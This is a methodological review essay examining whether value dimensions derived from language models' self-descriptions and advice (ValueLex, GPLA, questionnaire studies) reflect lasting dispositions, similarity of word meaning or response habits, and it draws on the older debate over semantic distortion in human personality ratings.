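# Do value dimensions extracted from language models' self-descriptions reflect dispositions or word meaning?

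## How value dimensions are extracted, and what the question is

A value dimension is a statistical summary of answers about values. Researchers ask many respondents many questions about values, look for questions whose answers rise and fall together, and name each group of questions, for example "concern for others" or "openness to change". Psychologists have studied people this way for decades, and researchers have more recently reported such dimensions for large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. Researchers disagree about what the dimensions measure in a language model. They may reflect lasting tendencies in how models behave, but they may also reflect the fact that some value words mean nearly the same thing, or the way models answer questionnaires.

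### Values, dispositions and self-report

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of values is the most widely cited, defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Honesty, for example, can matter at work, in sport and among strangers, so it is broader than an attitude to one particular thing. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, a chapter for the European Social Survey, Schwartz adds that trade-offs between values guide action. Going to church, for instance, may express tradition and conformity but work against hedonism and stimulation.

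A disposition is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way across different situations, including those where nobody asks about the tendency. A model disposed towards fairness would divide a budget evenly in a spreadsheet task where the word "fairness" never came up. Saucier (2007), in *Crucial Semantic and Linguistic Aspects of Personality*, distinguishes the attributes that describe a person from the underlying system that produces them, and a description can be accurate without explaining anything. Saucier also holds that a value dimension can count as a trait only if it rests on many items of wide-ranging content, which rules out an opinion on a single topic.

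Most of the evidence about values is self-report, in which respondents describe themselves by rating questionnaire items or listing words for their own values. An item is one statement, question or value word. Schwartz concedes that self-reports might be largely lip service, so he treats links to behavior as essential. For people, he can point to links with voting, choice of medical specialty and delinquency, among other behaviors.

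### Why researchers start from words

The choice of items often rests on the lexical hypothesis, which holds that the differences between people that matter most in their dealings with one another become single words in the language. Goldberg (1993), in *The structure of phenotypic personality traits*, traces the idea to Francis Galton, who consulted a dictionary in 1884 to estimate the number of words for personality. Saucier and Goldberg (2001), in *Lexical Studies of Indigenous Personality Factors*, describe a later team that began with 18,125 English terms and cut them to roughly 2,800 for stable traits. Goldberg reduced the list further to 540 terms, which students used to describe themselves and others. The ratings fell into five groups, now known as the Big Five personality factors.

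Saucier and Goldberg hold that trait words describe observable characteristics and need not name their causes. They also expect an attribute with many near-synonyms to appear as a factor, because speakers coin many words for what they care about. Finding that the words in a factor have similar meanings therefore does not undermine the lexical approach. But this argument depends on people having noticed differences among people. Language models learned an existing vocabulary from human text, and the words that distinguish people well may not distinguish models well.

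Schwartz built his list from theory instead, starting from the needs of individuals and groups. Its ten basic values are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Each covers several narrower values. For example, universalism includes social justice, and stimulation includes daring. The ten values form a circle in which neighbors share a motive and opposites conflict. Two axes summarize the circle: self-enhancement versus self-transcendence, and openness to change versus conservation. Schwartz tested the arrangement with multidimensional scaling, which maps items so that those with similar patterns of ratings lie close together. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues later divided the same circle into 19 values in *Refining the theory of basic individual values*.

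### Factor analysis with four words

Suppose that several hundred respondents rate how important four words are to them. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of ratings rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that one is no help in predicting the other. The ratings correlate like this:

| | Fairness | Justice | Boldness | Adventure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 1 | .8 | .1 | .1 |
| Justice | .8 | 1 | .1 | .1 |
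| Boldness | .1 | .1 | 1 | .8 |
| Adventure | .1 | .1 | .8 | 1 |

Factor analysis looks for a few dimensions that could account for such a table. Researchers usually begin by computing the table's eigenvalues, each of which gives the amount of variation that one dimension covers. The eigenvalues of a correlation table add up to the number of items (Newsom, 2025, *A Quick Primer on Exploratory Factor Analysis*). For the four words they are 2.0, 1.6, .2 and .2. The first dimension covers 2.0/4, or 50% of the variation, and the second covers 40%, so a researcher would keep these two and drop the rest. The choice is seldom this clear with real data. The most common rule is to keep every dimension with an eigenvalue above 1, but Newsom considers it less dependable than looking for the bend in a plot of the eigenvalues, which takes some judgment.

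A loading is a number that says how strongly an item goes with a dimension. At first all four words load .71 on the larger dimension, while on the smaller one, one pair loads .63 and the other −.63. Researchers rotate the dimensions to make this easier to interpret, turning the axes until each item loads highly on one and weakly on the other. Fairness and justice then load .95 on one dimension and .05 on the other, and boldness and adventure do the reverse. Together, the two dimensions still account for 90% of the variance. The researcher might name them "justice" and "daring", but those names are an interpretation, because the calculation uses only the numbers in the table.

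These figures come from principal components analysis, which treats all variation in the answers as something for the dimensions to cover. Factor analysis in the strict sense sets part of each answer aside as error. Its basic equation, as Revelle, in *The seductive beauty of latent variable models*, gives it, is:

answer = loading × score + remainder

For the four words, this version yields loadings of .89 and two dimensions that correlate at .125. Multiplying .89 by .89 gives about .8, the correlation between words in the same pair. Multiplying that by .125 gives about .1, the correlation between words in different pairs. Revelle, a personality psychologist who has strong doubts about how colleagues use the method, calls factors "convenient fictions" because they are one of several ways to organize a table of correlations.

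The score in the equation is a respondent's position on the dimension. In practice, researchers often just average the respondent's ratings of the relevant items. A respondent who rates fairness 6, justice 6, boldness 2 and adventure 3 scores 6 on the justice dimension and 2.5 on the daring dimension.

### Who the respondents are

Correlations can only be computed across respondents whose answers differ. In a human survey, each respondent is a person. In a study of language models, a "respondent" can be a whole model, or one model answering under a particular prompt, such as an instruction to speak as a nurse or a soldier. It can also be a single run of the same model on the same prompt, because models usually generate words partly at random. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the temperature setting controls how much the output varies. If the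 experimenter removes the randomness, every such run gives the same answer, and correlations can't be computed across the runs.

A dimension's meaning depends on whether ratings are correlated across models, characters or runs. If ratings of fairness and justice rise together across 50 models, the models differ in some way. If they rise together across 50 characters played by one model, the dimension describes how the model portrays characters, and the model may have no steady leaning of its own. If they rise together across repeated runs, the correlation shows only that ratings within a run agree while the runs differ. Pooling the data can hide this distinction, because 20 models given 50 prompts each produce 1,000 rows but still only 20 models to compare.

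### Internal consistency and validity

Internal consistency is how closely the items of one scale agree with one another. The usual index, Cronbach's alpha, depends on the number of items, *k*, and, for standardized items, on their average correlation, *r*:

alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

A scale of fairness and justice has an alpha of .89. Combining all four words into one scale lowers the average correlation to .33, but alpha is still .67, even though the scale now mixes two largely unrelated things.

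A scale is valid if it measures the trait or value it was designed to measure. High internal consistency does not establish validity. Arias and colleagues (2020), in *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, describe experiments by Andrew Maul in which people rated sentences of placeholder Latin, and then items that contained only a number. Internal consistency (alpha) was .96 both times. Rhemtulla, Borsboom and van Bork (2017), in *How to Measure Nothing*, reply that these results are less damning than they look. Factor analysis and alpha use only the correlations among items, so interchangeable items will always do well, while a random set of unlike items would not. They agree that self-reports are hard to validate from the responses alone, and ask for behavioral measures as well.

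A low alpha can also be misleading. Schwartz chose items to cover different aspects of each value, and the tradition scale of his portrait questionnaire had an alpha of only .37 in an Israeli student sample. Yet when Israeli students retook the questionnaire after two weeks, their two tradition scores correlated at .81. Among 200 Israelis, tradition also correlated with religiosity at .48, as the theory predicts.

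### Several ways to get the same table

Dispositions could produce the correlations among the four words. If some respondents tend to treat others evenly and report this accurately, they will rate both fairness and justice highly. A largely separate tendency to take risks would likewise lead respondents to rate both boldness and adventure highly.

Similarity of meaning could also produce this table. A respondent who has rated fairness 6 and answers consistently will give justice about a 6, even if the first rating was arbitrary. If one coin toss set the level for fairness and justice, another set it for boldness and adventure, and a little noise were added, the table would look much the same, even if no respondent had any tendency to act fairly or boldly.

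People's judgments of meaning alone can produce a structure similar to Schwartz's circle of values. In *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations* (Coelho, Hanel and colleagues, 2018), 109 psychology students judged how similar 16 of Schwartz's values were, pair by pair, on a scale from 0 to 100, without being asked how important the values were to them. Across this and six further studies, with 1,086 participants in Britain and Brazil, the resulting maps broadly matched Schwartz's circle. However, Coelho and colleagues cite earlier work in which the judged similarity of two values was only modestly related to the gap between their importance ratings (a correlation of −.26).

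Researchers can also compute similarity of meaning without asking respondents. A text embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An analyst could fill the four-by-four table with the similarities between the four words' embeddings and factor it in the usual way.

The correlations could also come from response habits, which are tendencies to choose one end of the scale, or one option label, whatever the item. Respondents who mark everything high raise all the correlations, which might account for the .1 across pairs. The .8 within pairs would require a habit that differs between the pairs. Perhaps respondents settle on one number per screen, and fairness and justice appear on one screen and boldness and adventure on the next. Or some respondents might present themselves as principled and others as lively. Arias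 and colleagues simulated 200 respondents in four unordered classes that roughly imitated careless styles of answering. Alpha was .87, and a model with a single dimension fitted almost perfectly, although the simulation contained no such dimension.

An opposition between values can come partly from the scoring. Schwartz recommends subtracting each respondent's average rating, because some people rate everything as important. With the four words, this correction changes the correlation across pairs from .1 to −.8, so justice and daring, which were nearly unrelated, become opposite ends of one dimension. The effect is extreme here because there are only four words.

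The accounts are also compatible. A model could have a real tendency towards fair dealing, treat "fairness" and "justice" as synonyms, and lean towards high numbers. The dispute is then over how much each contributes, which the correlation table alone cannot show.

### Structure and scores

Structure refers to which items go together, and scores are respondents' positions on the resulting dimensions. Schwartz reports the same basic circular arrangement of values in samples from 67 nations, but groups within those nations differ widely in their priorities. Israeli economics students, for instance, averaged 3.54 on power on a six-point scale, while humanities students averaged 2.66. Structure and scores are also mathematically distinct. If every respondent rated fairness and justice one point higher, all the justice scores would rise but the correlation table would not change.

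Word meaning mainly helps explain which words get similar ratings. It can explain why a model that gives fairness a 6 also gives justice a 6, but not why another model gives both words a 3. Even if embeddings reproduced every loading, the gap between those two models could still come from a difference in disposition or from a response habit, which may be as stable over time as a disposition.

Evidence about scores is also weak evidence about structure. Suppose models with high justice scores split money more evenly. The score would then predict behavior, but a rating of the single word "fairness" might predict the split equally well, so the result would not show that the four words form two dimensions. Conversely, finding Schwartz's circle in language models' answers would not show that any of the models acts on the values it rates highest.

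## The case that the dimensions are real dispositions

Two research teams have built value systems for language models from the models' own words, and both take the results to describe values that the models hold. *Beyond Human Norms* (Biedma, Yi and colleagues, 2024) introduced ValueLex, which works from lists of value words. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced GPLA, which scores values in the advice that models give. Other researchers have found that models answer psychological questionnaires in stable and distinctive ways. If models give stable answers, differ from one another, and have scores that match how safely they behave, lasting tendencies are a natural explanation.

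### ValueLex: dimensions from lists of words

Biedma and colleagues extend the lexical hypothesis from people to models. They assume that a model's important values take the form of single words somewhere in its parameters, the numbers it learns in training. Their reason is that models get their beliefs and preferences only from training text, where words such as "fairness" and "efficiency" already carry values. They also doubt that theories of human values fit models. In their example, a model asked whether sanctity matters to it replies that it has no inherent sacredness, but that accuracy, objectivity and respect are important to it.

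The researchers gave 32 models 15 versions of one request, such as "Give me words that describe your set of values." The models included GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral Large, and the newest were from early 2024. To get more respondents, the researchers ran each model under several sampling settings, including temperature and top-p, which limits the model to the most likely next words. They counted each combination of model and settings as a respondent, which made 525. They then used matching rules and GPT-4 to extract the value words from the answers. This yielded 43,884 words, about 84 per respondent, but only 197 different ones.

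Three steps turned the words into dimensions. Factor analysis looked for words that tended to appear in the same answers, and the eigenvalues set the number of dimensions. A procedure called k-means then regrouped the words by their embeddings. Finally, GPT-4 chose a name for each group. The result was three dimensions with two parts each:

| Dimension | Part | Typical words |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Self-competent | accuracy, knowledge, improvement |
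| | User-oriented | helpful, factual, informative |
| Character | Social | friendliness, empathetic |
| | Idealistic | altruism, patriotism, freedom |
| Integrity | Professional | confidentiality, explainability |
| | Ethical | unbiased, justice |

Biedma and colleagues then measured where each model stood, using a test that does not mention values. The models completed 50 sentence openings, such as "My greatest worry is" and "Success means", and GPT-4 rated how far each completion agreed with each dimension. Its ratings matched human ratings well (a weighted kappa of .8, where 1 is perfect agreement). Models trained to follow instructions leaned towards Competence, and larger models leaned further. These results are the study's best evidence for dispositions, because the models were no longer listing their values. But the completions are still self-descriptions. One model wrote that its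 greatest worry was that its training data might not be representative enough, which is little evidence of what it would do with unrepresentative data.

The k-means step is a more serious problem. The analyst chooses the number of groups, and the program places that many centers among the word embeddings. It assigns each word to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its words, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Given fairness, justice, boldness and adventure, and set to find two groups, it would almost certainly pair fairness with justice and boldness with adventure, whatever answers the models had given. Because this step groups words by similarity of meaning, the coherence of the final ValueLex groups is not evidence against the view that value dimensions reflect word meaning. The factor analysis alone might be, but Biedma and colleagues report no loadings, fit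 or internal consistency for it, so it is unclear how much of the three-part structure existed before the clustering.

The sample is also a weakness because the 525 respondents come from only 32 models. Each model appears about 16 times, and its copies differ only in how randomly they choose words. If one company's models habitually write "accuracy, fairness, transparency" and another's write "kindness, respect, empathy", those words would form two factors. The factors would reflect real differences between models, but those could be differences in stock phrases.

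Biedma and colleagues add that the three dimensions do not conflict with one another, unlike the opposing values on Schwartz's circle. They suggest that this is because models lack the personal motives that set achievement against benevolence in people. A simpler explanation may be that respondents can list admirable words without ever having to give up one value for another. Schwartz expects values to guide action in such trade-offs.

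### The models that had no training in following instructions

Developers first train a model to continue text, then to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. Biedma and colleagues repeated the procedure with models that had been through only the first stage. They formed 183 respondents from these models, which produced 11,652 words. Of these, 564 were distinct, almost three times as many as in the first list, and they included religion, family, money and marriage. The resulting dimensions resembled Schwartz's two axes, change versus conservation and transcendence versus enhancement. Biedma and colleagues conclude that these models absorb human values from their training text, and that later training replaces them with a more specialized set.

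Yet the same models, which had the most human-like structure, scored close to neutral on the sentence-completion test, and Biedma and colleagues found no significant value orientation in them. One model continued the word "I" with a question about upgrading the memory in a computer. The structure most likely came from the human text the models had learned to imitate. GPT-4 may also have contributed to it, since it named the dimensions and must have been trained on text about Schwartz's theory. A familiar and orderly structure can therefore appear without a disposition behind it, though this does not rule out dispositions in models with further training.

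### GPLA: dimensions from free text

Ye and colleagues object that direct questions invite socially acceptable answers and miss values that appear only in particular situations, so in GPLA they never ask a model about its values. They began with four existing collections of text written by models, and used language models to extract value-laden statements and name the values behind them. This gave 1,183 values. They then removed values that overlapped in wording or embedding, keeping the more frequent of each pair, which left 123. The filter is an improvement, since a factor can no longer arise just because the list repeats the same idea many times. But it missed some overlaps, such as equity and equality, which both remained, as did timeliness and punctuality.

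The team generated one request for advice for each of the 123 values, in the style of "Should I choose a career that I love or a career that pays well?" They put all 123 requests to 33 models, the newest of which, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, date from 2024. Each model answered under 21 instructions, and each pairing of model and instruction counted as one respondent, for a total of 693.

The scoring method comes from an earlier paper with the same first author. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, call it GPV. One language model breaks a response into short statements. A second, ValueLlama, which the team made by giving the open model Llama 3 8B extra training, judges whether a statement is relevant to a given value. If it is, ValueLlama estimates the probability that the statement supports the value and the probability that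 it opposes it:

score = *p*(support) − *p*(oppose)

A statement with a .90 chance of supporting equality and a .05 chance of opposing it scores .85. A respondent's score for equality is the average over all relevant statements. On 200 test items about values not included in its training, ValueLlama classified relevance correctly 90% of the time and support or opposition correctly 91.5% of the time.

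Principal components analysis of the 693 respondents produced five dimensions. The plot of eigenvalues bent at the fifth or sixth, and the team kept five because these had high internal consistency. The last column below shows the average correlation that would produce each alpha, which we calculated from the formula for alpha and which does not appear in the paper.

| Dimension | Values with high loadings | Number of values | Alpha | Implied average correlation |
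|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | equity, empathy, teamwork | 43 | .957 | .34 |
| Risk-taking | challenge, boldness, adventure | 24 | .919 | .32 |
| Rule-following | realism, order, responsibility | 15 | .842 | .26 |
| Self-competence | confidence, impact, proactivity | 6 | .761 | .35 |
| Rationality | objectivity, evidence-based, logic | 4 | .722 | .39 |

Social responsibility has a far higher alpha than rationality because it contains more values, not because those values correlate more strongly with each other. Ye and colleagues also dropped about 30 of the 123 values to get clear loadings and good internal consistency, so the alphas partly reflect that selection.

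The dimensions relate to one another in a plausible way. Social responsibility, rule-following and rationality correlate positively with each other and negatively with risk-taking. Ye and colleagues also compared scores from two sets of prompts, one that resembled a psychological test and one designed to provoke harmful answers. For 17 models under the default instruction, a model's two value profiles correlated at .87 on average, although the correlation for an early version of Mistral 7B was only .19. The high average looks like the consistency across situations that a disposition requires. However, if nearly all models score high on social responsibility and low on risk-taking, the profiles of two different models would also correlate strongly. Ye and colleagues do not report correlations between different models, so the .87 cannot be compared with them.

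### The re-analysis of ValueLex

In an appendix, Ye and colleagues tested whether words that appear together in ValueLex's lists represent correlated values. They matched each ValueLex word to whichever of Schwartz's ten values had the closest embedding, then counted how often words for one value appeared alongside words for another. Schwartz's theory arranges the values in a circle, so words for neighboring values should appear together more often than words for opposite ones. Words for power and achievement did appear together, but the rest of the pattern mostly contradicted the theory. They concluded that appearing together in a list does not show that two values are correlated.

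The way words were matched to values makes this less decisive than it seems. When Ye and colleagues required a minimum similarity, they found no ValueLex word for achievement, self-direction or hedonism. The co-occurrence count has no such minimum, so any words it assigns to those three values are poor matches. Yet achievement is one of only two values that fit the theory's predictions.

A human value structure is also a doubtful standard for judging the dimensions. Biedma and colleagues claim that trained models have a value system unlike the human one, so they would expect a mismatch with Schwartz. Ye and colleagues make a similar claim for GPLA and present the poor fit of Schwartz's values to their own data as a point in its favor, so they cannot easily treat the same mismatch as a fault in ValueLex. A match would not have shown that the dimensions were dispositions either, because the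 students in Coelho and colleagues' study roughly reproduced Schwartz's circle just by judging how similar the values were.

The mismatch suggests that models don't list words together because the words have similar meanings. If they did, the circle should have appeared at least in outline. Perhaps models avoid repeating themselves within a list, and offer one word for honesty, one for kindness and one for skill. In that case, the factor analysis in ValueLex would not have grouped words by meaning, and the k-means step is even more likely to be the source of the tidy groups.

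### How the scoring and the prompts could create GPLA's structure

GPLA avoids self-report, but it relies on a single judge, ValueLlama, to score every value from the same texts. Suppose a model advises a manager to split a bonus evenly among the team. ValueLlama may count this as support for equity, equality, teamwork and justice. Models that often give such advice will then score high on all four values, and the four will correlate across models. The resulting dimension would reflect a real difference in how often models recommend an even split. But the four scores would come from the same observation rather than four independent ones, and which values end up in the same dimension would depend on how ValueLlama interprets their names.

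In the GPV paper, Ye and colleagues compared GPV with self-report questionnaires on 17 models. In the questionnaire answers, almost all of Schwartz's values correlated positively with one another, and subtracting each model's average did not bring out the expected structure. With GPV, neighboring values correlated positively and opposite values negatively. The team credits this partly to the scoring model, ValueLlama, which learned in training how values relate to one another and so produces more coherent measurements. They regard this as an advantage, but it makes it harder to tell what the dimensions measure, because some of the structure comes from the scorer.

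Their results for people support the same conclusion. They scored 791 blogs with GPV, and the ten values formed a map that broadly resembled Schwartz's circle. They also scored the blogs with an older tool that counts value-related words. For Schwartz's four broad groups of values, the two tools' scores for the same group correlated at only .04 to .09. The older tool misses values that a writer implies without naming, which may explain the low correlations. Even so, GPV's scores formed a sensible structure when there was little evidence that they were accurate for individual people.

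The 21 instructions are a second possible source of structure. One is the neutral "You are a helpful assistant." Each of the other 20 tells the model to hold a particular value, for example by answering as an assistant that desires "having an exciting life" or "obeying all rules and laws". Nineteen of these correspond to the 19 values into which Schwartz and colleagues divided the circle, and the last concerns animal welfare. As a result, 660 of the 693 respondents are models that were instructed to hold a particular value.

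The risk-taking dimension looks very much like a product of those instructions. Boldness and adventure load on its positive side, and stability, conformity, safety and tradition on its negative side. Its scores correlate at −.78 with Schwartz's security and −.72 with conformity, but about .6 with stimulation and self-direction. This pattern is close to Schwartz's axis of openness to change versus conservation, which the instructions had built into the data. The instructions come from *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, in which Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) found that models' agreement with human value structure depends on the prompt and is strong under instructions of this kind.

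Ye and colleagues defend the instructions by arguing that changing the temperature does not change a model's values and that companies often give their models roles. Both points are fair, and a study of how models act in assigned roles needs such instructions. But the resulting dimensions describe how models respond to being told what to value. An analyst could check this by subtracting the average score under each instruction before looking for dimensions, which would leave only differences between models. With 33 models and 123 values, the result would be unreliable, but it would address the question more directly.

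### Fit and the prediction of safety

Ye and colleagues test GPLA against Schwartz's values in three ways. The first is confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher specifies which items belong to which dimension and checks how well that arrangement reproduces the correlations between items. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which ranges from 0 (no better than assuming the items are unrelated) to 1 (a perfect fit). Researchers usually look for at least .90. GPLA's five dimensions scored .68, Schwartz's four broad groups .56, and his ten values .23.

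So GPLA does better, but its fit would normally count as poor. On RMSEA, another common measure, where lower is better and .08 is a usual ceiling, GPLA scored .12, slightly worse than the .10 and .11 for Schwartz's groupings. The comparison's design also favors GPLA. The team derived GPLA's dimensions from half of the data and tested them on the other half, but does not say that it kept each model's answers within one half. It assigned the values in its list to Schwartz's categories by embedding similarity, so it tested only an embedding-based approximation of his theory.

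A low CFI does not necessarily rule out real dispositions, because long personality inventories often have one. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) found five dimensions with alphas of at least .93 but a CFI of only .646. Contreras relies instead on the loadings, which stayed nearly the same in separate halves of the data and when each developer's models were left out in turn. Similar checks would make GPLA more convincing.

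Predicting safety matters more for the disposition view because it links the dimensions to what models do. Ye and colleagues trained a simple classifier to use two models' value scores to tell which model is safer. It was right 87% of the time with GPLA's dimensions, 81% with Schwartz's four groups and 74% with his ten values, compared with 50% for guessing.

The safety ratings and the value scores both come from responses to prompts in SALAD-Bench, a large set that tests whether models give harmful answers. Ye and colleagues state that they measured values in the models' replies to these prompts, following the GPV paper, which used a random sample of 100. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon earns a good safety rating, and ValueLlama will probably score a similar refusal as supporting responsibility and lawfulness. The classifier then predicts the safety rating from another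 description of the same kind of behavior. This shows that the value scores capture something relevant to safety, but a disposition has to carry over to other situations. The team had already scored the models' answers to 123 ordinary requests for advice, and predicting safety from those scores would have been a much better test.

The margin is also small. The GPV paper describes 17 models, split at random 30 times into nine for training, four for tuning and four for testing. Four models make only six pairs, so 87% is about 5.2 correct pairs out of six, and 81% is about 4.9. In the same paper, six dimensions that the social psychologist Geert Hofstede devised to compare national cultures reached 86%, so a high score probably doesn't show that language models have the value system being tested.

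The GPV paper attributes the method's success in predicting safety to measuring values in the specific context, and contrasts models with people, whose values it calls stable. This explanation counts against lasting dispositions in models. If it is right, the scores predict safety well because they describe how a model responds to dangerous requests, and they might predict little about how it divides money or reviews a colleague's work.

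In the third test, Ye and colleagues used each value system as a target for training a model. Training towards GPLA's dimensions gave slightly better scores than training towards Schwartz's values, at 2.16 against 2.13 for helpfulness and −1.26 against −1.40 for harmlessness. GPLA may therefore be a good vocabulary for telling a model how to behave, whether or not models differ along its five dimensions without such training.

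### Stable questionnaire profiles

The wider argument for dispositions also draws on personality tests, so it does not depend on any one list of values. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) tested models' questionnaire answers by the standards psychologists apply to people's. They gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44. They varied the prompts by combining 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer options, which made 1,250 simulated respondents per model. The models rated each item separately, so they could not match their answers to earlier ones.

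In the best models, GPT-4o and the largest version of Google's Flan-PaLM, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated at .90 on average. In models not trained to follow instructions, the correlations were near zero. The traits also related to other questionnaires much as they do in people. In Flan-PaLM, conscientiousness correlated at .74 with achievement and .73 with conformity on a revised version of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire. Adding adjectives to the prompt raised or lowered traits, and the changes also appeared in social media posts that the models wrote. This shows that a personality prompt can have a broad effect on behavior, beyond questionnaire answers.

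All of this variation is within single models, however, so the agreement shows only that a model can portray 1,250 slightly different characters consistently. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that this ability comes from the same mechanisms that help models follow instructions and understand language. That explanation fits the word-meaning account at least as well as the dispositional one. The version published in Nature Machine Intelligence, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (2025), limits the claim to "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations".

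Newer work compares whole models, as the disposition view requires. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave seven questionnaires to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each model answered five times in English and five times in Chinese. The models differed on 19 of 20 dimensions. Kimi-K2, for instance, stood out for accepting dominance and inequality between groups. These differences are too regular to be noise, since a model's repeated profiles were much closer to one another than to other models' profiles, and an analyst could identify the model from its answers.

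They are also compatible with several explanations. Switching the language raised some of a model's scores and lowered others. The models gave no usable answer to 13% of the items. That rate ranged from 2% for one of Google's models to 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2, so a profile is recognizable partly by which questions the model declines. Shao and colleagues describe the profiles as response tendencies shaped by training and warn against reading them as human-like traits.

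Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, go further and conclude that models have an intrinsic value system. They sent each of 106 models 150,000 queries based on the World Values Survey, then converted the models' answers, and those of some 95,000 people, to scores on Schwartz's ten values. The models clustered tightly, mostly outside the range of human national groups. Of the 21 models they examined more closely, 11 varied less in their answers than the population of any country. Individual answers varied from run to run around a stable center, which Zhang and colleagues take to be the model's values.

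A stable center is good evidence that the answers are not random. But part of the argument that the center resists correction rests on an emoji-prediction task in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 repeated wrong answers, and repeating that kind of mistake does not obviously reflect a value. The finding also concerns scores more than structure. A value that every model holds equally strongly could be a real disposition, and factor analysis could still miss it.

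Stable differences between models may also have little to do with the trait a questionnaire is named after. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single component covered 47% of the variation in the questionnaire scores. This component was closely tied to questionnaires on empathy, mindfulness and personality. Models high on it more readily endorsed statements about inner experience and tended to give fewer socially desirable answers. Two models could therefore differ reliably on an empathy scale because one more readily claims to have feelings.

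The values that models appear to favor also depend on the method. Ye and colleagues report in their review that models lean towards universalism, benevolence, conformity and security, and away from power and achievement. But when the GPV study scored free text from 17 models, all of them supported achievement and opposed conformity. The two findings cover different sets of models, and a questionnaire rating differs from a score for advice. Still, a general disposition towards conformity should appear under both methods, and models favored conformity under one and opposed it under the other.

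## The semantic criticism of human trait ratings, and the replies

From the 1960s to the 1980s, anthropologists and psychologists had a similar argument about whether personality dimensions, which came from people rating one another, reflected word meaning. Critics held that raters assume behaviors occur together when the words for them have similar meanings. Defenders replied that nobody can describe behavior without relying on the meanings of words, so ratings were bound to match meaning to some extent.

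### Implicit personality theory

Suppose someone has to rate a colleague on 20 traits, including how talkative, adventurous and sociable the colleague is. The rater has often heard the colleague talk in meetings but has never seen them travel or go to a party. The rater therefore guesses the last two ratings, perhaps from a general belief that talkative people are also adventurous and sociable. Psychologists call a set of beliefs about which traits go together an implicit personality theory. If many raters share the same beliefs, their ratings of the three traits will correlate, and factor analysis will produce an extraversion dimension even if the traits don't go together in the behavior of the people rated.

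In 1966, Passini and Norman studied raters who knew next to nothing about the people they rated. The ratings still reproduced a familiar set of personality factors, as Semin and Greenslade (1985) recount in *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings*. Most of that structure must have come from the raters. Mulaik had raised the same suspicion in a 1964 paper titled "Are personality factors raters' conceptual factors?"

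The psychologist Theodore Newcomb had already noticed the problem at a boys' summer camp in 1931. Observers recorded what the boys did and later rated the same boys on the same behaviors. Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, reprint the correlations for 30 boys and five behaviors related to extraversion. Loud expressions of delight or disapproval correlated with talking at the table at only .08 in the records, but at .92 in the ratings. Across all ten pairs of behaviors, the correlations average .16 in the records and .76 in the ratings.

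Newcomb also found that raters agreed about behaviors they had not seen. Their ratings agreed at .64 for behaviors that at most one rater had observed, such as making one's bed, and at .71 for behaviors that many had observed, such as lying around. Newcomb reasoned that if guesses agree this well, agreement on the other items is poor evidence of accuracy.

### D'Andrade's argument about language

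In a 1965 essay, the anthropologist Roy D'Andrade made the suspicion more specific. Shweder (2020), a longtime collaborator, quotes its opening warning in the memoir *Roy G. D'Andrade*: it is easy to "confuse propositions about the world with propositions about language". D'Andrade found that people's judgments of how similar trait words are could reproduce the structure that psychologists had found in personality ratings. On this account, "talkative", "adventurous" and "sociable" form a group mainly because the words have similar meanings, and the behaviors need not occur together. Shweder's example is a recluse who may well be talkative at a dinner party.

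The psychologist Walter Mischel reached a compatible conclusion in 1968 from studies of behavior. When researchers watched children directly, the ones who often asked their teacher for help were not typically the ones who sought attention or stayed physically close, though all three behaviors look like signs of dependency. Such signs did correlate strongly when people filled in rating forms from memory. D'Andrade thought the act of rating produced these high correlations.

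### The three-table test

D'Andrade and Richard Shweder, also an anthropologist, developed this idea into the systematic distortion hypothesis. According to it, people rating others from memory replace the question of which behaviors occurred together with the easier question of which behaviors have similar meanings. Shweder and D'Andrade tested the hypothesis by comparing three tables.

The first table comes from records that observers make while watching a group, noting each time someone gives advice, agrees, criticizes and so on. The analyst counts these acts for each person and correlates the counts across people. For the second table, the same observers rate the same people from memory, and the analyst correlates the ratings. The third table lists judgments of how similar each pair of behavior words is in meaning, so it contains no information about the people observed.

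Each table has one number for every pair of behaviors. With 11 behaviors there are 55 pairs, so the analyst can write out each table as a list of 55 numbers and correlate the lists. If raters remember accurately, the ratings should resemble the records. If they fill in the ratings from word meaning, the ratings should resemble the similarity judgments more closely. Shweder and D'Andrade's 1979 review of seven studies gave these averages:

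| Tables compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings and similarity of meaning | .75 |
| Records and similarity of meaning | .26 |
| Records and ratings | .25 |

Shweder and D'Andrade accepted that individuals may differ in stable ways, but denied that those differences are organized into the broad traits that the factors seem to reveal.

One of their own studies shows how far records and ratings can diverge. Three observers coded a videotaped conversation among four family members and later rated the family members. The correlations below are rank correlations, which compare only the order of the four people.

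| Pair of behaviors | In the records | In the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Agree and disagree | 1.00 | −.42 |
| Agree and comply | −.67 | .28 |
| Advise and suggest | .00 | .51 |
| Criticize and ridicule | .67 | .39 |

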